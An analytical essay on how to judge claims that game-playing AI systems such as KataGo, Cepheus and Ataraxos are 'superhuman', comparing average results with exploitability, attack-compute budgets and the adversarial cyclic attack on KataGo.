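*AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects stories about surprising results from AI systems. Its examples include unexpected strategies from Libratus and from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. It presents these strategies as "definitive proof" that AI can surpass human performance on constrained problems.

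General scales of AI capability can work the same way. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) has a level called superintelligence. To reach it, a system must outperform groups of experts in every family of tasks tested, among other conditions. The comparison for each family uses

> margin = (system's average quality − experts' average quality) / standard error of the difference

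and a margin of about 2 is enough. Suppose a family has 100 tasks, each scored from 0 to 100. On 99 of them the system scores 90 and the experts score 80. On the last one the system scores 0 and the experts score 90. The average difference is (99 × 10 − 90) / 100 = 9 points. The differences have a standard deviation of 10, so the standard error is 10 / √100 = 1 and the margin is 9. The system passes easily, although anyone who could choose the task would pick the last one every time.

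The best argument for relying on averages is that people judge human players this way. World champions receive their titles without anyone computing a best response to their play. AlphaGo lost one of its five games, but *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* notes that everyone still agreed that human dominance in Go was over. In most large games, average results are also the only evidence available.

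However, people tend to read more into "superhuman" than an average can support. The post's writer knew a lot about Go, but had taken the word to mean that humans couldn't win. The writer had also wrongly assumed that any program able to beat KataGo must be strong at Go in general, and that no human could copy what it did.

### Results against prepared humans

The post's title states the opposing view, that a program isn't superhuman if people can reliably beat it, no matter who discovered the winning strategy. An earlier version of the title said that Go was no longer "solved", but the author changed it after readers objected that a game is solved only when someone has worked out perfect play.

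The main objection was that Pelrine owed his wins to a computer that had trained against KataGo on a huge scale. Besides comparing this to ordinary chess preparation, the author replies that nobody can memorise an answer to everything KataGo might do, so a player has to learn a general idea and work out how to apply it in each new position. The author thinks this is what learning chess or Go consists of.

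The author accepts that some wins don't count. If a computer discovered that two silly opening moves would give the chess champion Magnus Carlsen a stroke, and he then played at random, winning that way wouldn't count as beating him at chess. The cyclic attack is far from that case, because Pelrine still had to surround the ring, count the race to capture it and hold enough territory elsewhere.

This view also depends on an average, but over a different population. KataGo would win nearly every game against professionals who have never heard of the attack, but it might lose most games against people who have studied it and play as well as Pelrine. Much of the dispute is therefore about which humans belong in D, the population that any average-case claim has to specify.

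Comparing a program with prepared humans requires deciding whether to count only what people know now or also what they could learn. People became able to beat the 2022 network when Wang and colleagues published the adversary's games, although the network had not changed. It stopped being superhuman on publication if only current knowledge counts, but it never was superhuman if what people could learn also counts. Under the second standard, nobody can confirm that a program is superhuman while its worst case is unknown. Libratus and Ataraxos, for example, might have weaknesses that a person could learn to exploit in an afternoon.

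### Superhuman and robust as separate properties

Wang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by calling KataGo superhuman, even in their title, and stating separately that its worst-case performance is poor. They assumed it had weaknesses, because perfect play in Go is infeasible, and wanted to learn how hard these were to find. They chose Go partly because players compete against each other, so one would expect a program with good average results to have good worst-case results too.

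Tseng and colleagues write in the same way, but add a stronger term, "consistently superhuman", for a system whose worst case is better than average human performance. None of the Go programs they tested meets that standard.

If reports keep the claims separate, a new exploit changes what people know about a program's robustness, but they don't have to revise what they said about its average strength. This seems to me the most accurate way to report results, as long as reports state the limits as prominently as the claim. A headline that says only "superhuman" will still mislead readers who think it means that people can't win.

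### The program that always resigns

Requiring that no opponent can reliably beat a superhuman program would be stricter than anything these writers propose, and in chess it can fail to distinguish a strong program from a useless one. In Timbers and colleagues' comparison, a strong program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

The reason is that chess has only three results. There is no luck and no hidden information, so if a program's moves are fixed as well, its best response gets the same result every time. Score a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and suppose that perfect play leads to a draw, as most players believe. Then the exploitability of a program playing White is either

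> 0 − 0 = 0, if no opponent can beat it, or 0 − (−1) = 1, if some opponent can

The same holds for Black, so the average over both colours can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A program with one losing line as each colour scores 1, and so does the program that resigns. Go has no draws when the compensation for moving second includes a half-point, so the average can only be 0 or 1.

Exploitability has a much finer scale in poker because players win different numbers of chips, the cards vary, and good strategies randomise. It can take almost any value, from under 1 mbb per hand for Cepheus to 750 mbb for a player who always folds.

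Randomising can produce exploitability values between 0 and 1 in chess too, but they can be misleading. Suppose a program has ten versions, each with one losing line that the others don't have, and all ten play identically until one of those lines begins. If the program picks a version at random before each game, an opponent can steer towards only one line and wins one game in ten. The exploitability falls from 1 to 0.1, although every version still has its losing line.

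Timbers and colleagues conclude that exact exploitability is "neither feasible nor useful" in large games such as chess and Go. They suggest measuring how hard an exploit is to learn, which does distinguish the program that always resigns from the strong program. An opponent needs no skill to beat the program that always resigns, and wins the first game. Suppose that beating the strong program takes 20 exact moves, each chosen from 30 legal moves. Only one of the 30^20, or about 3.5 × 10^29, possible sequences wins. A learning attacker can do better than blind guessing only if it gets some sign of progress along the way.

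### Exploitability for a given budget

One can write this suggestion as a function. Let T(c) be the set of opponents that an attacker can produce with budget c. Then

> exploitability of s at budget c = v − min over t in T(c) of u(s, t)

Raising the budget c can only add opponents, so this number never falls. With an unlimited budget, it equals ordinary exploitability. A program that always resigns has the maximum value even at the smallest budget, while a strong program's value might stay low until c is enormous.

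In Go, v is 0 when the players alternate colours. If an adversary wins a share w of its games, the program's average payoff is (1 − w) − w = 1 − 2w, so its exploitability at that budget is at least 2w − 1. The table applies this bound to some of the attacks on KataGo. The budget is in days on a V100 graphics processor and includes the training of any earlier adversary that the attack started from.

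| Victim | Visits | Attacker's V100 days | Adversary's win rate | 2w − 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 network | No search | 20 | 99.9% | 0.998 |
| 2022 network | 4,096 | 2,223 | 97.3% | 0.946 |
| 2022 network | 10 million | 2,223 | 72% | 0.44 |
| May 2024 network | 65,536 | 3,671 | 56% | 0.12 |
| Network after nine rounds of defence | 4,096 | 1,401 | 4% | −0.92 |
| Network after nine rounds of defence | 4,096 | 7,337 | 59% | 0.18 |

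A negative number means the attacker did worse than a copy of the program would. The last two rows are for the same network, so the −0.92 reflects a weak attacker rather than a robust program.

These figures also depend on how good the attack method is. When Timbers and colleagues trained their attacker against a chess player that moves at random, the attacker still drew about a tenth of its games. A better method would presumably have won nearly all of them with the same computation. Each figure is therefore an upper limit on the computation needed to exploit a program, and new methods can lower it even if the program stays the same.

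The budget covers only the search for an exploit. Wang and colleagues spent 2,223 V100 days finding one, and Pelrine could then use it after studying some game records. If many people can attack a program, the effort needed to find an exploit matters until someone publishes it, and then the effort needed to copy it matters more.

### Blunders, attack costs and thinking time

Tseng and colleagues turn these ideas into three criteria. A program fails the first, human robustness, if an observer who knows everything about the game could hand some of the program's decisions to a person who would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result than the program.

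Each part of the definition rules out an unwanted case:

- The person has ordinary skill in the game, a standard borrowed from patent law. Stricter versions could use a professional or a world champion.
- The observer chooses the moments, because a person can't be expected to know in advance where a program will fail. The person gets no hindsight about the moves themselves.
- The better choice must be consistent, since anyone can guess right once.
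- It must also be intentional. Some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which might block an attack by accident, and they would lose this protection as they improved.
- In Go, a substantially better result means winning a game that the program would have lost.

The definition also has to specify which opponents count. Otherwise, one could invent an opponent that beats every program but resigns against any human.

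None of the defended Go programs meets even the weakest version, because an amateur who took over from the program could save the ring, or not offer the two stones in the gift attack.

The criterion is harder to apply to games with hidden information. In Go, a move from a winning position either keeps the win or loses it. In poker or Stratego, as Sokota and colleagues explain, the value of a decision also depends on what the player would have done with other cards or pieces. Folding a particular hand may be fine if the program calls with enough similar hands, but a serious mistake if it folds them all. A person who takes over for one decision can't correct that pattern.

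The second criterion is what Tseng and colleagues call training-compute robustness, the least computation needed to train an adversary that achieves a given win rate. The adversary may use no more computation per move than the program it attacks. Without that limit, an attacker could win just by giving a copy of the program more computation per move.

An attacker could win about half its games against a program by repeating the program's training to get an equally strong player, so a 50% win rate never requires more compute than that training used. An attacker who has the program's weights could copy them and get the same result without any training. A win rate therefore indicates a particular weakness only if it is clearly above 50% and was reached with a fraction of the program's training compute. The cyclic attack won 97.3% of its games using about 14% of that compute.

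The third criterion, inference-compute robustness, measures how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as it gets more computation per move. The baseline is how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself. No defended network improved as quickly against its strongest adversary. A program that needs far more extra computation against the adversary than against its copy isn't finding its own mistakes efficiently.

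A program can meet one criterion and fail another. With enough search, the network from the nine-round defence nearly always beat the adversary that leaves its stones open to capture, but with less search it usually lost through blunders an amateur would avoid. Whether the defence is good enough depends on how much time the program gets per move in practice.

### Applying the same test to people

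No human plays perfect chess or Go, so every human champion is exploitable too. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* predicts that an adversary trained against a perfect simulation of Carlsen would beat him consistently. If having a winning strategy against it were enough to disqualify KataGo as superhuman, comparing it with human champions would be odd, because they would fail the same test.

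The author thinks the difference is who could use the strategy. Only another elite grandmaster could exploit whatever an adversary might find in Carlsen's play, while KataGo loses to an adversary that plays like a novice. This is plausible, since Carlsen would notice a simple trap, but nobody can run the experiment.

Nobody can question a champion as extensively as Wang and colleagues questioned KataGo. The training settings in Tseng and colleagues' paper imply that the original cyclic adversary learned from roughly 136 million positions in games against KataGo. A champion who spent ten seconds on one reply for each of them would need

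> 136 million × 10 seconds ≈ 43 years

without sleeping. This leaves out all the replies that the adversary looked up during its searches.

Champions also adapt. One commenter on the post expects that Carlsen would have an answer ready if he kept playing an opening with a known refutation. A human Go player who loses a ring of stones needs only one explanation to avoid the same loss, and Tseng and colleagues say that even novices find the defence easy to learn. A frozen copy of KataGo will keep making the same mistake.

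KataGo together with its developer is a fairer comparison, because Wu can retrain it, but it learns much more slowly than a person. Wu reported that after two months of training on positions with rings, KataGo's judgments had changed dramatically but were still improving, and that some kinds of ring seemed harder for it to learn than others.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses "superhuman adaptable intelligence" for a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. It recommends measuring how long adaptation takes instead of testing a fixed list of skills. The proposal is about learning new tasks, but it could be applied to new attacks by counting how many times a program loses to a trick before it stops falling for it. KataGo would do badly by that count compared with a human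 amateur.

A fair comparison between a program and a champion would hold several things equal:

1. Both sides get the same number of practice games and the same access to records of the other's play. If one side may train against a copy, the result is a test of robustness and says little about how people would do in the same position.
2. Either both sides may change their play between games or the series is too short for either to learn much.
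3. Both may prepare with computers, and neither may use outside help during a game.
4. The time limits and rules are ones that both have practised with.

In the match between Ataraxos and Niemeijer, only Niemeijer could adapt. Sokota and colleagues quote Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, who considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos. The handicap makes Ataraxos's 85% score (counting draws as half a win) more impressive, but the score still shows only what one expert could find in 20 games.

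Under equal conditions of this kind, KataGo would probably have passed in 2022, before anyone discovered the problem with rings. It would fail now if its opponents could read what others had published and it could not be retrained in response. The comparison with people therefore supports calling KataGo stronger than any human at ordinary Go. The blunders still count against it, because humans of ordinary skill avoid them under the same conditions.

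### Three programs compared

The table applies the different standards to the 2022 KataGo network, Cepheus and the Generals.io agent.

| Standard | KataGo | Cepheus | Generals.io agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beats the best humans on average | Yes, by estimate | Can't lose more than 0.986 mbb per hand on average; winnings against top humans not measured | Yes, on one site |
| Prepared humans can't reliably beat it | Fails | Passes, by calculation | No human has; none had an adversary's games to study |
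| Exploitability | At least 0.95 out of 1 at 4,096 visits | 0.986 mbb per hand | Not measured |
| No losing blunders that a human would avoid | Fails | Not tested directly, but a perfect opponent gains only 0.986 mbb per hand from all its mistakes | Not measured |
| High cost of training an attacker | At most 14% of its own training for a 97% win rate | No budget is enough to win more than 0.986 mbb per hand | Not measured |
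| Recovers with more thinking time | Partly: still loses 72% of games with 2,400 times the search | Doesn't apply, because it doesn't search | Doesn't apply, because it doesn't search |

Cepheus has by far the best worst case, though the table contains no match result for it. A match would add little, because the exploitability calculation already covers every human opponent. Neither a match nor the exploitability figure would show how much Cepheus wins from weak players.

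The gaps for the Generals.io agent matter more because its training gives no guarantee. The network that Straka and colleagues entered in the ladder is an average over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. They expected averaging to make it robust to a wider range of opponents, since it preserves responses that the latest version may have lost. They tested this by playing the averaged version against the latest one, and at the end of training the averaged version was ahead by 32 Elo points. That lead corresponds to a score of about 55% against one opponent, and doesn't show how either version would do against an adversary.

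Filling these gaps would take little compute by the standards of Go. The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, or 28 processor-days. The cyclic attack used 14% of its victim's training compute, which here would be about four processor-days. Straka and colleagues have released their training code and a simulator that runs more than 40 million turns per second on one processor, so anyone with a copy of the trained network could try an attack. A failed attack with this much compute wouldn't prove that the agent is robust, but a successful one would settle the question quickly.

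### What the claim is for

Someone who reviews their own games with KataGo mostly needs good judgment in ordinary positions. Large ring-shaped groups in danger of capture are rare in normal games, so KataGo's weakness in judging them seldom matters, and the user can learn to recognise it. Low exploitability wouldn't be sufficient, because a learner's games are full of positions that arise only after mistakes, and even an unexploitable program can misjudge those. For this purpose, the share of correct moves in positions from real games is more informative than any match result.

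For a match against a champion, the relevant number is the expected result against that champion under the agreed conditions. That result depends heavily on preparation. A program that has played in public for years faces a higher risk than an equally exploitable program appearing for the first time, because the champion can study its past games.

In a money game against weak players, the relevant number is average winnings against them. An owner who wants profit would choose a restricted Nash response over an equilibrium strategy, provided that strong players can't join the table or the program stops when they do.

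A system that anyone can attack needs a worst-case test. Timbers and colleagues mention automated trading, where a competitor could train a program to exploit someone else's strategy. The owner could use the same method to find the weakness first. Keeping the system private offers limited protection, because attacks developed against public programs can also work against private ones. The owner should ask what an attacker could achieve with a realistic budget, and what anyone could do with the exploit once it is published.

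Average results are especially unreliable when a program faces attackers, because attackers choose how often to play. A program's win rate can fall from 99% to about 50% if its one adversary starts playing often instead of rarely, even though no player's skill has changed.
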